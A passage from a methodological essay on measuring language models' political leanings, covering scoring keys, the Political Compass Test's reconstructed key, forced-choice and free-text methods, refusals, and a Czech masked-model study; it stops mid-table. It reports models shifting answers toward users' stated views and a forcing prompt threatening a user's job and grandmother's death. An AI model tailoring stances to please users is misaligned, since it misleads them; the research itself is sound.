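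Experts also can't tell from reading a statement how respondents will understand it. Bruinsma studied voting advice applications such as the Wahl-O-Mat and found that users don't always understand the questions or use the answer options as intended. The resulting scales were poor, and the political maps built on them were hard to interpret. Rewriting a question from a positive to a negative form changed the answers and the match between user and party, so a statement's direction affects how people respond as well as how their answers are scored.

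### Factor loadings

Factor analysis replaces the expert's guess about which statements belong together with evidence from people's answers. Researchers have applied it to political beliefs since the 1940s, as *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025) recounts. With two factors, the model for statement *j* is

*xⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + εⱼ*

where *xⱼ* is a person's standardized answer, *F₁* and *F₂* are the person's positions on the two factors, and *εⱼ* is everything else that affects the answer. The numbers *λⱼ₁* and *λⱼ₂* are the statement's loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is simply the correlation between the answers and the factor, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that the factor accounts for.

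The invented statement "The state should pay for childcare so that mothers can take jobs" might load 0.50 on an economic factor and 0.45 on a cultural one. The economic factor would then account for 25% of the variation in answers and the cultural factor for 20%, leaving 55% unexplained. Researchers commonly ignore loadings below about 0.3 or 0.4, but both of these are higher. They can drop the statement, count it towards both scales, or put it on the scale with the slightly higher loading, but the statistics don't determine which option is best.

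The sign of a statement's loading gives its direction. If agreement with most statements on a factor means wanting more redistribution, a statement with a negative loading is reverse-keyed. Reversing every sign fits the data equally well, so a person still has to read the statements to decide which end of the factor is "equity" and to name the factor.

The main advantage over expert judgement is that the answers can reveal the researcher's mistakes. Two statements that seem to express the same value may be nearly unrelated. The main drawback is that the result is specific to the population that gave the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation between social and economic positions of 0.54 in the United States, −0.16 in Hungary, and a median of 0.01 across 96 countries. A factor analysis of American answers could easily put taxes and abortion on one factor, and the resulting key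 would make little sense for Hungarians. The human data also can't show whether the key makes sense for a language model.

Weights can also come from how well each question predicts party identification. Pew Research Center's *How we placed you* describes a quiz made of questions associated with party identification. The analysts used logistic regression to predict whether a person was a Republican or a Democrat, and gave more weight to questions that better predicted party independently of the others. This ties the score to something outside the questionnaire, but also to American parties as they were in March 2016, when Pew did the survey. An answer about trade might have deserved a different weight a few years earlier or later, even if the respondent's view of trade had not changed.

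A published key at least lets readers criticize how statements were assigned. Pew Research Center (2012) listed the statements it counted as social in an earlier version of its party quiz. They concerned newcomers from other countries, single parents, same-sex marriage, abortion, and never doubting the existence of God. Under PI34's four dimensions, the statement about newcomers would fit in-group loyalty better than cultural liberalism, and the one about God is a statement of faith that many left-wing believers would accept. Pew also disclosed that it had worded the quiz questions on marriage and abortion somewhat differently from those in the survey it used for its calculations.

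### Computing the score

The arithmetic behind the dockworker's scores, for answers from 1 to 5, has two steps. The researcher first converts each answer *xⱼ* into a score *yⱼ*:

*yⱼ = xⱼ* for an ordinary statement

*yⱼ = 6 − xⱼ* for a reverse-keyed statement

The score on the dimension is the mean over its *n* statements:

*S = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n*

With unequal weights, the researcher multiplies each *yⱼ* by its weight and divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*.

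Here are the invented answers of a trade unionist with traditional views on the family. The fifth statement is the one about childcare.

| Statement | Scale | Answer | Score after keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The rich should pay much higher taxes. | Economic equity | 5 | 5 |
| B. Top managers deserve whatever salary they can get. | Economic equity, reversed | 2 | 4 |
| C. Couples should be free to divorce for any reason. | Cultural liberalism | 2 | 2 |
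| D. Young children need their mother at home. | Cultural liberalism, reversed | 4 | 2 |
| E. The state should pay for childcare so that mothers can take jobs. | Undecided | 1 | 1 |

Statement E could count towards economic equity, because public childcare helps poorer families most. It could also count towards cultural liberalism, because it concerns the roles of men and women. The choice changes both scores:

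| E counts towards | Economic equity | Cultural liberalism |
|---|---|---|
| Economic equity | (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3.33 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2.00 |
| Cultural liberalism | (5 + 4)/2 = 4.50 | (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67 |
| Both | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Neither | 4.50 | 2.00 |

With the same five answers, the trade unionist scores as either a firm egalitarian or barely above the middle of the scale. Adding a statement with score *y* to a scale of *n* statements with mean *m* changes the mean by (*y* − *m*)/(*n* + 1). For economic equity, the change is (1 − 4.5)/3 = −1.17. If the scale had already contained nine statements, the change would have been only −0.35. A misplaced statement therefore distorts the mean most when the scale is short and the statement's score is far from the mean of the others.

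The trade unionist's answer to D suggests that they rejected E because they object to mothers working, which is a reason to count E as cultural. But a supporter of small government who is in favor of mothers working might also reject E, because of the cost. No placement is right for both. I would drop the statement, or split it into one about paying for childcare and another about mothers having jobs.

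A mistake about direction is easier to make and can be just as serious. If the researcher forgets to reverse B, the trade unionist's answer stays at 2 instead of changing to 4, and the economic equity score (leaving E out) falls from 4.50 to 3.50. The mistake can't be seen in an answer of 3, since 6 − 3 is also 3.

### The Political Compass Test and its unpublished key

The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, is the questionnaire that researchers have most often given to language models. Each of its 62 statements has four answer options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 (left or libertarian) and 10 (right or authoritarian), but doesn't publish the scoring key.

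The statements appear on six pages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) count seven statements on the country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. One of the economic statements is that globalisation should mainly serve humanity rather than transnational corporations, and few people would probably favour the corporations.

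Supporters of the test have practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a consistent and manageable basis for comparing many models, and cites earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on several tests. That agreement supports using the test to find out roughly which side a model is on, but gives much less reason to trust a one-point difference between two models.

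The advantage of an unpublished key is that the website scores everyone's answers the same way. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) relied on this. The researchers put each statement to the models with the options in two orders, averaged the results, and entered the 62 final answers on the website. But the website returns only two numbers, so researchers can't see which statements produced them, check whether the assignments are sensible, or tell whether the key has changed since an earlier study.

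Outsiders can recover a hidden scoring key by experiment. In *Vote Compass 2016*, a blogger describes doing this for an Australian voting website after a bug placed the blogger too far towards the conservative end. The blogger answered "strongly agree" to one question and "neutral" to all the others, then counted how many pixels the dot moved on the screen.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did the same for the Political Compass Test with more machinery. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted them to the website and recorded the coordinates. They then assumed that each coordinate is a sum:

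*C = b + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)*

where *b* is a constant and *w_q(a_q)* is the number of points that answer *a_q* to statement *q* contributes. With four options per statement, there are 62 × 4 = 248 possible contributions. Not all of them are separately knowable, because adding a point to all four options of a statement and subtracting it from *b* changes nothing. Only the differences between a statement's options matter, which leaves 62 × 3 + 1 = 187 unknowns, so a few hundred sets of answers are enough.

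Debevc and colleagues fitted the weights on 322 of the sets and used them to predict the coordinates of the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on each axis, which leaves little doubt that the key is a sum of this kind and that they recovered it.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average change from one extreme answer to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
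| Smallest and largest change | 0.75 to 1.38 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Statements split by the direction of agreement | 9 and 9 | 12 and 31 |
| Variance of the coordinate under random answers | 3.91 | 1.54 |

No statement counts towards both axes. One, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the website, and the coordinates stayed the same. The page headings don't reliably show which axis a statement counts towards, since 18 statements count as economic but only 14 are on the economy page.

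Earlier reconstructions are close but not identical. Gurgurov and colleagues used one with 17 economic and 45 social statements. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used weights from an earlier study of ChatGPT and, like Debevc and colleagues, report 18 and 43. They add up the weights on each axis and convert the sums as follows:

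*economic = sum/8 + 0.38*

*social = sum/19.5 + 2.41*

A study that scores the test offline should say which version it used.

Economic statements have a larger weight because there are fewer of them and both axes are 20 points long. The 18 economic statements are weighted 1.11 each and the 43 statements on the other axis 0.47 each, so both totals come to about 20.

Changing one answer can still have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model has an economic coordinate of −0.8 and changes one answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a statement where agreement is right-wing. The coordinate rises by about 1.11, to 0.31, which moves the model from left of centre to right of centre. The same change on a social statement would raise a coordinate of −0.8 only to about −0.33. A change from "disagree" to "agree" has a smaller effect on either axis. The economic coordinate also varies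 more when answers are random, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the social coordinate.

In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' English results, GPT-4o averaged −5.683 on the economic axis over four runs, and GPT-5.2 averaged −5.714. If one extreme answer changed to its opposite in a single run, the average would move by about 0.28, nine times the gap between the models, so these scores can't meaningfully rank them. When the researchers compared the models' Spanish and English answers, five statements accounted for 57% of the total change on the economic axis and 38% on the social axis. If every statement had contributed equally, those shares would have been 28% and 12%, so a few statements can have a disproportionate effect even on the social axis, which is the longer scale.

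The Political Compass Test is not especially bad in this respect. On any scale of *n* equally weighted statements, changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1/*n* of its range. That is about 2% for 43 statements, 6% for 18, and 12.5% for eight, which is about the average length of a scale in PI34.

The split in direction is a more serious fault. A model that answered "strongly disagree" to everything would land at about zero on the economic axis, where the directions balance, but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing can therefore look like a view about authority. Debevc and colleagues also point out that there is no reason to think the centre of the compass, (0, 0), is the position of an average member of the public in any country.

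### A selection based on theory

Faulborn and colleagues object to the Political Compass Test on more basic grounds. Its makers have published little about how they developed the statements or whom they tested them on. Some statements are loaded, and others, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no clear connection to politics.

Faulborn and colleagues base their alternative on political scientists' usual description of an ideology as a set of connected, stable ideas. By that description, a model that argues for both sides of a question has no ideology to measure. Research on the American public also suggests separate economic and cultural dimensions. The researchers therefore took statements about political leaning from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have used and documented for decades.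 They added the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test for comparison, for a total of 89.

GPT-4 rewrote each statement twice, once in different words and once so that it expressed the opposite political view. For example, the opposite of a statement approving of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections was one favouring a democratic leader who answers to both. One researcher checked all 178 new versions and found two failures, which GPT-4 then corrected. Because GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, the researchers repeated the analysis with statements rewritten by a Llama model, and the results hardly changed.

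They combined the three versions with ten ways of asking, including no introduction at all, and put each combination to 11 models three times, which gave 88,110 responses. Nine of the ten ways of asking allowed free-form answers, so the researchers trained a classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They kept only labels with a classifier confidence of at least 90%. These labels were very accurate on a hand-coded test set (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but the rule discarded about a third of the data. If hedged answers are harder to classify, the remaining answers will make the models look more decided than they are.

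The score compares agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements. For each side, with *A* answers agreeing, *D* disagreeing and *N* neutral,

*Bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)*

and the total is

*(Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2*

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and is neutral on 20. Its left bias is 0.40. If it agrees with 25 of 100 right-wing statements and disagrees with 55, its right bias is −0.30, and the total is (−0.30 − 0.40)/2 = −0.35. A model that agrees with everything gets zero, so the formula does what balanced reverse-keying does. A model that is neutral about everything also gets zero. The researchers computed the score separately for economic and cultural statements.

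No model came out clearly on the right. Instruction-tuned models were further left than their base models, which were near zero with wide margins of error. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, while GPT-4 was close to the centre. Prompt wording affected base models most. One Llama 2 model looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". All of these models are now several generations old, so the comparison of the two questionnaires is the more lasting result.

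Faulborn and colleagues ranked the 11 models by each questionnaire and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. Tau was 0.71 for the economic dimension and 0.60 for the cultural one. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, about eight pairs were in opposite orders on the economic dimension and 11 on the cultural one. Across both dimensions, which of two models ranked further left depended on the questionnaire in roughly one case in six.

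Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models, notably GPT-3.5. I think the evidence shows only that the two sets of statements give different results. The test exaggerates bias only if the WVS statements measure it correctly, and although they are far better documented, they also cover different issues. The researchers also labelled the compass's statements themselves and weighted them equally instead of using its own key, so the differences come from the statements and these labels. The labels are limited to two dimensions, "economic" and "cultural", so a statement about strong leaders has to be classed as cultural, along with statements about sexual morality.

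Faulborn and colleagues' clearest example of a disagreement concerns government assistance. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass Test statement that people who could work but refuse to should not expect support from society, an answer that counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the WVS statement "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for," which counts as left-wing. The researchers attribute the disagreement to framing, and the first statement does describe an unsympathetic case.

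The two answers don't contradict each other. Plenty of people want a generous welfare state that expects those who can work to do so, and many trade unionists would agree with both statements. One statement is about who deserves help, and the other is about how much the government should do. A scoring key that treats them as opposite ends of one dimension gives this common, coherent position a score of zero. Before attributing such a pair of answers to a flaw in the model or the wording, a researcher should check whether a sensible person could give both.

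## Getting an answer and turning it into a score

Researchers can get a model's answers in several ways, and these methods estimate different things. Two studies can therefore publish different scores for the same model and the same statements without either having made a mistake.

### One statement at a time or a running questionnaire

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to present a questionnaire. In single-item presentation, each statement starts a new conversation. In sequential presentation, the statements follow one another in the same conversation, so the model's earlier answers are part of its input. In a battery, one prompt contains all the statements and the model answers them in a single reply.

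Single-item presentation estimates how a model responds to a statement on its own. The other two methods estimate how it responds to a statement given everything that came before. If the first answer leans left, later answers may too, because language models tend to continue a text consistently. The answers would then agree more than if each had been given separately, and the scale would look more reliable than it is.

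Kreutner and colleagues tested the three on a different task, in which models played 7,530 participants in an American election survey and answered 16 questions about their feelings towards social groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the answers of simulated subgroups were about 8% closer to those of the real ones with the battery than with single items, and the battery took about half the computing time. They recommend the battery as the default for questionnaires with long descriptions of a person. Single items are the safer choice for measuring a model's own default answers, because there is no human answer to match and 34 short prompts take little computing time.

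### Forcing a choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier works that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them had instructed the models to pick one of the four options. To test the effect of this instruction, Röttger and colleagues gave the test's 62 statements to ten chat models from 2023, at temperature zero. They first included the options but did not tell the models to choose one.

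Most models then rarely gave a valid answer. Three of the four GPT models gave none, and the fourth gave one. Llama 2 13B gave valid answers to 45.2% of the statements, and a version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate, at 75.8%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. Ninety-five contained a disclaimer about having no opinions, but only six were plain refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, so some of the answers that the test counts as invalid express a political lean.

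The models then received four instructions meant to force a choice. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while at least 80.6% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but mostly stopped answering when the prompt contained threats. A forced-choice score therefore estimates what a model answers under one particular instruction, and that instruction also determines which models can be scored.

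Röttger and colleagues varied the opening question in ten ways for the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. One change was to ask for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral's position on the compass moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Each model's two most distant positions were further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another, and Mistral did so on 14.

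Finally, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post about the statement, and were told to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the forced-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. The evidence for the rightward shift is thin, since the percentages they report mean that four of the six economic answers that changed moved right for GPT-3.5, and seven of ten for Mistral. The libertarian shift may mostly reflect a general drop in agreement, because agreeing is the authoritarian answer to most of the test's social statements.

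Newer models are more likely to give a usable answer, but not all of them do so reliably. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. On ordinary survey questions with five answer options, GPT-6 Luna gave a usable answer every time, Claude Haiku 5.5 92% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 48% of the time. Gemini mostly failed because it wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating.

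Multiple-choice and free-text answers give different scores. For seven models with downloadable weights, multiple-choice scores and scores for free text of up to 50 words correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected answers in both formats only for prompts with politically loaded wording, so the agreement might differ for neutral statements.

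### Reading the first word

A researcher can read the probabilities a model assigns to the first word of an answer instead of having it write the answer out. This is the natural method for masked language models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that it also suited base models because they follow instructions so poorly that their free continuations are often impossible to interpret.

Chat models are different because their answers may begin with "Sure" or "As an AI" instead of an option letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 Pew questions about public issues, ten times each with the options in a different order. They compared the option letter most likely to be the first word with the option given in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but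 not all. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C was the most likely option letter about 85% of the time for the 70B model, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Researchers often keep only the probabilities of the listed answers and rescale them to add up to 1, which hides refusals. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.11 to "Agree", 0.09 to "Disagree", and 0.80 to "As" (the start of a disclaimer). Rescaling the first two gives 0.55 and 0.45, but a model that never wrote disclaimers could produce the same figures. The rescaled probabilities describe the model's answers only in the fifth of cases in which it answers immediately, so the researcher should also report how much probability fell outside the listed answers.

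*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer, using 32 million simulated survey responses from ten models. It tested whether the answer stayed the same when the options had letters or were in reverse order. Among the largest models, agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.27 for first-word probabilities, 0.74 when the software allowed the model to output only a valid option, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The models were playing survey participants, so these figures may not apply to default answers, but they give little reason to prefer first-word probabilities for chat models.

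In one of the eight methods, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option. These percentages predict how answers would be distributed, which may not match how often the model itself would give each answer. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has often determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the probabilities at that point describe only one line of reasoning. To learn how often the model agrees, the researcher has to sample the reasoning repeatedly.

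### One item, three scores

Now take an invented item where agreement earns 4 points and disagreement 2, and a model that answers "agree" with probability 0.55 and "disagree" with probability 0.45. The expected score weights each answer by its probability:

*0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 3.1*

With twenty sampled answers, the mean will be near 3.1, with a standard error of

*2 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20) = 0.22*

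| Method | Reported score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 4 | The model's most common answer |
| Expected score | 3.1 | The average over endlessly many answers |
| Mean of twenty samples | About 3.1, give or take 0.22 | The same average, with sampling error |
| One sample | 4 or 2 | The same average, with very large sampling error |

In about a quarter of such sets of twenty samples, disagreements outnumber agreements and the mean falls below 3. Averaging over a scale of several items reduces the error. For eight items like this one, the error is 0.08 with twenty samples per item and 0.35 with one sample per item.

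Taking the most likely answer has a different problem, which more items don't solve. A model with these probabilities on all eight items scores 4.0, and so does a model that agrees with probability 0.95 every time, although their expected scores are 3.1 and 3.9. Small changes in probability can also cause large changes in the score. If a new wording lowers the probability of agreement from 0.55 to 0.45, the score drops from 4 to 2, while the expected score only drops from 3.1 to 2.9. Röttger and colleagues worked at temperature zero, so some of the reversals they found between wordings may have come from near-ties like this.

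Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, told models to take a left-wing or right-wing position and measured how far their answers to yes/no questions moved. They scored the same questions in two ways, by counting those on which "yes" was the more likely answer and by averaging the probability of "yes". For Gemma 2 2B and two small GPT-5 models, the count changed markedly but the average changed much less, so these models look far more adaptable on the first measure than on the second.

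Part of the difference for the GPT-5 models may come from how their answers were sampled. OpenAI does not reveal these models' probabilities, so Bianchi and colleagues estimated them from ten runs at the maximum temperature. With two possible answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.75. Repeated runs at a high temperature therefore make a model's answers look more evenly split than they are in ordinary use.

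The number of samples needed depends on the model. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt five times. On multiple-choice questions, Command A's five answers differed by less than 0.02 points on average on a five-point scale, so a single run would have been enough. Qwen 3.6 27B's answers differed by about 1.5 points or more, and on up to 17% of prompts they fell on both sides of the midpoint. A small pilot with repeated runs shows how much a model's answers vary.

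### Scoring free text

Free text needs a further step to become a number. A stance classifier is a program that sorts a text into categories such as "agree", "disagree" and "neither". A judging model is a general language model that follows written instructions to place the text on a scale. Both make mistakes, and averaging over more answers doesn't remove them. If a classifier confuses agreement and disagreement at a rate *e* in both directions, and the true share of agreement is *p*, the measured share is

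*p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e*

If the classifier mislabels 10% of agreeing answers and 10% of disagreeing ones, a model that agrees 90% of the time appears to agree 82% of the time. Errors that are equally common in both directions therefore make a model look more moderate. If the classifier mistakes disagreement for agreement more often than the reverse, the score shifts to one side.

Error rates vary widely with the method used to classify answers. Wang and colleagues had to identify which option a model had chosen in a written answer. Searching the text for the option's wording or letter was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time when given no examples, and 99% after training on about 1,000 hand-labelled answers. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as the classifier, and it matched human labels on 199 of 200 answers, but its task was easy because the prompts had required a clear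 stance.

Hedged answers are harder to score. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three judging models rate each text from 1 to 5 and took the median. On answers from the seven open-weight models, pairs of judges chose the same side, or both chose neutral, in 70% to 78% of cases. On answers from GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they did so in only 40% to 58%. Human ratings of 200 answers agreed well with the median (a correlation of 0.85), but all 200 came from open-weight models, so this check did not cover the models on whose answers the judges disagreed most.

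Some results depend more on the choice of judge than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how far scores moved when a prompt used one side's political vocabulary instead of the other's. Using a single judge's scores instead of the median across judges changed these differences by only 0.09 points on average. But the share of open-weight models' answers that crossed the midpoint was 7.8% according to one judge and 20.5% according to another. Averages are therefore safer to report than counts of answers that cross the midpoint.

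Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), two models scored answers from six chat systems. Their scores correlated at 0.92 with each other but only 0.74 with a human coder's. Two models can misread hedged answers in the same way, so a study needs human labels for the kind of text it scores.

Free-text answers still depend on how the prompt is written. Chalkidis compared prompts made by filling topics into fixed templates with more natural ones written by a language model. For the same tested model and topic, the two kinds of prompt led to systematically different estimates of political stance, even when they were meant to be neutral.

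### Refusals and hedged answers

Refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts a model declining to help with a request, and reports rates of 1% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Grok 4.3. Timoneda asked whether abortion should be legal, pressed twice for a direct answer, and also counted as refusals replies that described both sides without endorsing any view. By this definition, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time and Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time. The other four systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time.

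The refusal rate also depends on whether refusals are counted by conversation or by topic. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations in which the user asked directly for its opinion, but it refused all three kinds of simulated user on only 7.9% of topics. Refusals almost disappeared when the user argued a position instead of asking.

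The simplest treatment is to drop refusals and average the rest. This is harmless only if the missing answers would have had the same average as the others. Suppose a cultural liberalism scale has five statements about marriage and divorce, on which a model scores 4, and three about abortion, on which it would score 2 if it answered. Its full score is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2)/8 = 3.25. If it refuses the abortion statements and the researcher drops them, the score is 4.0. In general, when a share *r* of the statements is missing, the error is

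*r × (mean of the answered statements − mean of the missing ones)*

which here is 3/8 × (4 − 2) = 0.75. A second model with the same leanings that answered everything would look considerably less liberal, although the two differ only in what they refuse.

Refusals cluster by topic. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user to the model before asking survey questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 72% of questions about abortion but 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. Refusals can also depend on who or what the question mentions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters rated the candidates in the 2024 American election, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), some models mostly failed to answer in one experimental condition and others in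 another, so differences between conditions may partly reflect which answers are missing.

Dropping a statement for every model if one model refuses it keeps the comparison fair but changes what the scale covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) left out European survey questions that at least one model refused completely. One of them asked for the respondent's position on the left-right scale, which is an important question in a study of political values.

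Another option is to score refusals at the midpoint, which would give the model in the example a score of 3.63. This treats declining to answer as a moderate opinion, and Timoneda objects that the two are different. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to answer about abortion 76% of the time. When it did answer, its average ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 on a ten-point scale of support for legal abortion, depending on the views the user had expressed. With refusals scored at 5, it looked fairly moderate whatever the user's views. Offering a neutral option doesn't solve the problem either, since Kreutner and colleagues report that most models choose a middle category significantly more often when there is one.

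Researchers can also repeat the question until the model answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated it up to five times. The result then describes the answers a persistent user would get, which may be unusual. For Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.62 points overall, but 0.47 among answers that came only after a retry.

A more cautious method is to calculate bounds by giving every missing answer the lowest possible score and then the highest. For the model in the example, the bounds are 2.88 and 4.38, so it could be on either side of the midpoint. Bounds are most useful when refusals are rare. Timoneda measured how far a system's answers on abortion moved towards the user's opinion with each step on a five-step scale of user views. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 0.79 points, with bounds of 0.32 and 1.08, so the missing answers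 could not have changed the direction. For DeepSeek it was 1.53, with bounds of −2.04 and 2.76, so the direction is uncertain. Gemma 4 refused all 900 times, so there is no stance to estimate.

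## A worked example: 34 statements put to six Czech models

Masked language models only fill in hidden words, so they never refuse to answer. This makes them convenient for following a measurement from the first statement to the final score. Al Ali and Libovický put the 34 PI34 statements to six such models and compared the scores with a survey of Czech people. The models were small and dated even when the study came out in 2024. Most of their scores were near the middle of the scale, although the ratings behind them were spread from one end to the other.

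Researchers had documented gender bias in many language models, and Al Ali and Libovický wanted to know where it came from. A model might have absorbed the political values of the people who wrote its training text, or it might only copy patterns of words. If it had absorbed those values, its political answers should differ between female and male speakers in roughly the way that Czech women and men differ. Three of the six models, RobeCzech, Czert and FERNET News, were trained only on Czech text. The other three, Multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Slavic BERT, were trained on several languages.

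### From a statement to a sentence with a gap

In Czech, the past tense shows the speaker's gender: a woman *řekla* ("said") and a man *řekl*. The test sentences relied on this one word:

*Řekla, že souhlasí s tím, že …* ("She said that she agrees that …")

*Řekl, že souhlasí s tím, že …* ("He said that he agrees that …")

A PI34 statement completed the sentence. For disagreement, the researchers used *nesouhlasí*, the same verb with a negative prefix. Everything else had to be gender-neutral, so they reworded some statements. For example, the Czech adjective for "proud" changes with gender, and "I am proud of the history of my country" became, roughly, "feels pride in the history of their country". Each statement gave four sentences, for a total of 136 per model.

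The researchers then hid the verb and recorded its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the missing word. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable word.

### Correcting for sentences that fit both verbs

The log-probabilities of "agrees" and "disagrees" rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71 for the feminine sentences and 0.63 for the masculine ones, although one would expect a statement that makes one verb probable to make the other improbable. This is probably because both mostly reflect how well any verb of this kind fits the sentence, so both are higher when the statement is smooth and ordinary than when it is clumsy. Masked models also handle negation poorly, and the two verbs here differ by only two letters.

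The researchers therefore needed to know how the two numbers are related when politics plays no part. They had ChatGPT write 100 apolitical statements, such as "pizza is delicious" and "tea is better than coffee", and fitted a straight line through zero to the results:

*LogAgree = a · LogDisagree + err*

The slope *a* describes the usual relationship, and *err* is how far a particular statement departs from it. If *err* is positive, the model tilts towards "agrees" more than usual. The researchers assumed that these departures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, and estimated *a* and *σ* from the 100 statements. For each political statement they then calculated

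*P = Φ(err/σ)*

*rating = 4P + 1*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. *P* falls between 0 and 1, so the rating falls between 1 and 5, like the answers in the survey.

This example for one statement uses invented numbers. Suppose LogDisagree is −8.0 and *a* is 0.95. The line then predicts a LogAgree of 0.95 × (−8.0) = −7.6. If the model's LogAgree is −7.0, *err* is 0.6. With a *σ* of 0.8, *err/σ* is 0.75, *P* is about 0.77 and the rating is about 4.1. On a reverse-keyed statement, the score would be 6 − 4.1 = 1.9.

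Converted from natural logarithms, the probability of "disagrees" is about 0.03% and that of "agrees" is about 0.09%, or 2.7 times as much. The line predicts a ratio of 1.5. A researcher who subtracted one log-probability from the other would in effect set *a* to 1 and count the whole difference of 1.0 as agreement, even though 0.4 of it is typical of any statement.

A model's rating is a rank rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A rating of 4.1 means that the model's tilt towards "agrees" was stronger than one would expect for about 77% of apolitical statements, whereas a person who answers 4 has chosen "agree". It is therefore unclear how large a difference a half-point gap between a model and the Czech public represents.

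The choice of apolitical statements also matters, because it decides where the middle of the scale lies. Most people would accept nearly all 100 of them, such as "water is essential for life" and "kindness is important". If a model's probabilities reflect content at all, a rating of 3 means that it agrees with a statement about as readily as with a truism, and a political statement that it favours only mildly would fall below 3. This shift cancels out on a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed statements, but it moves the average on an unbalanced one. A few of the 100 statements are also political, including "education should be free for all" and "animals have rights and deserve respect". A better set would include equal numbers of statements that people accept and statements that they reject.

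### What the models scored

The table gives the average ratings, with women or feminine sentences first and men or masculine sentences second.

| | Tribalism | Cultural liberalism | Anti-authoritarianism | Economic equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3.2 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 3.1 / 3.1 |
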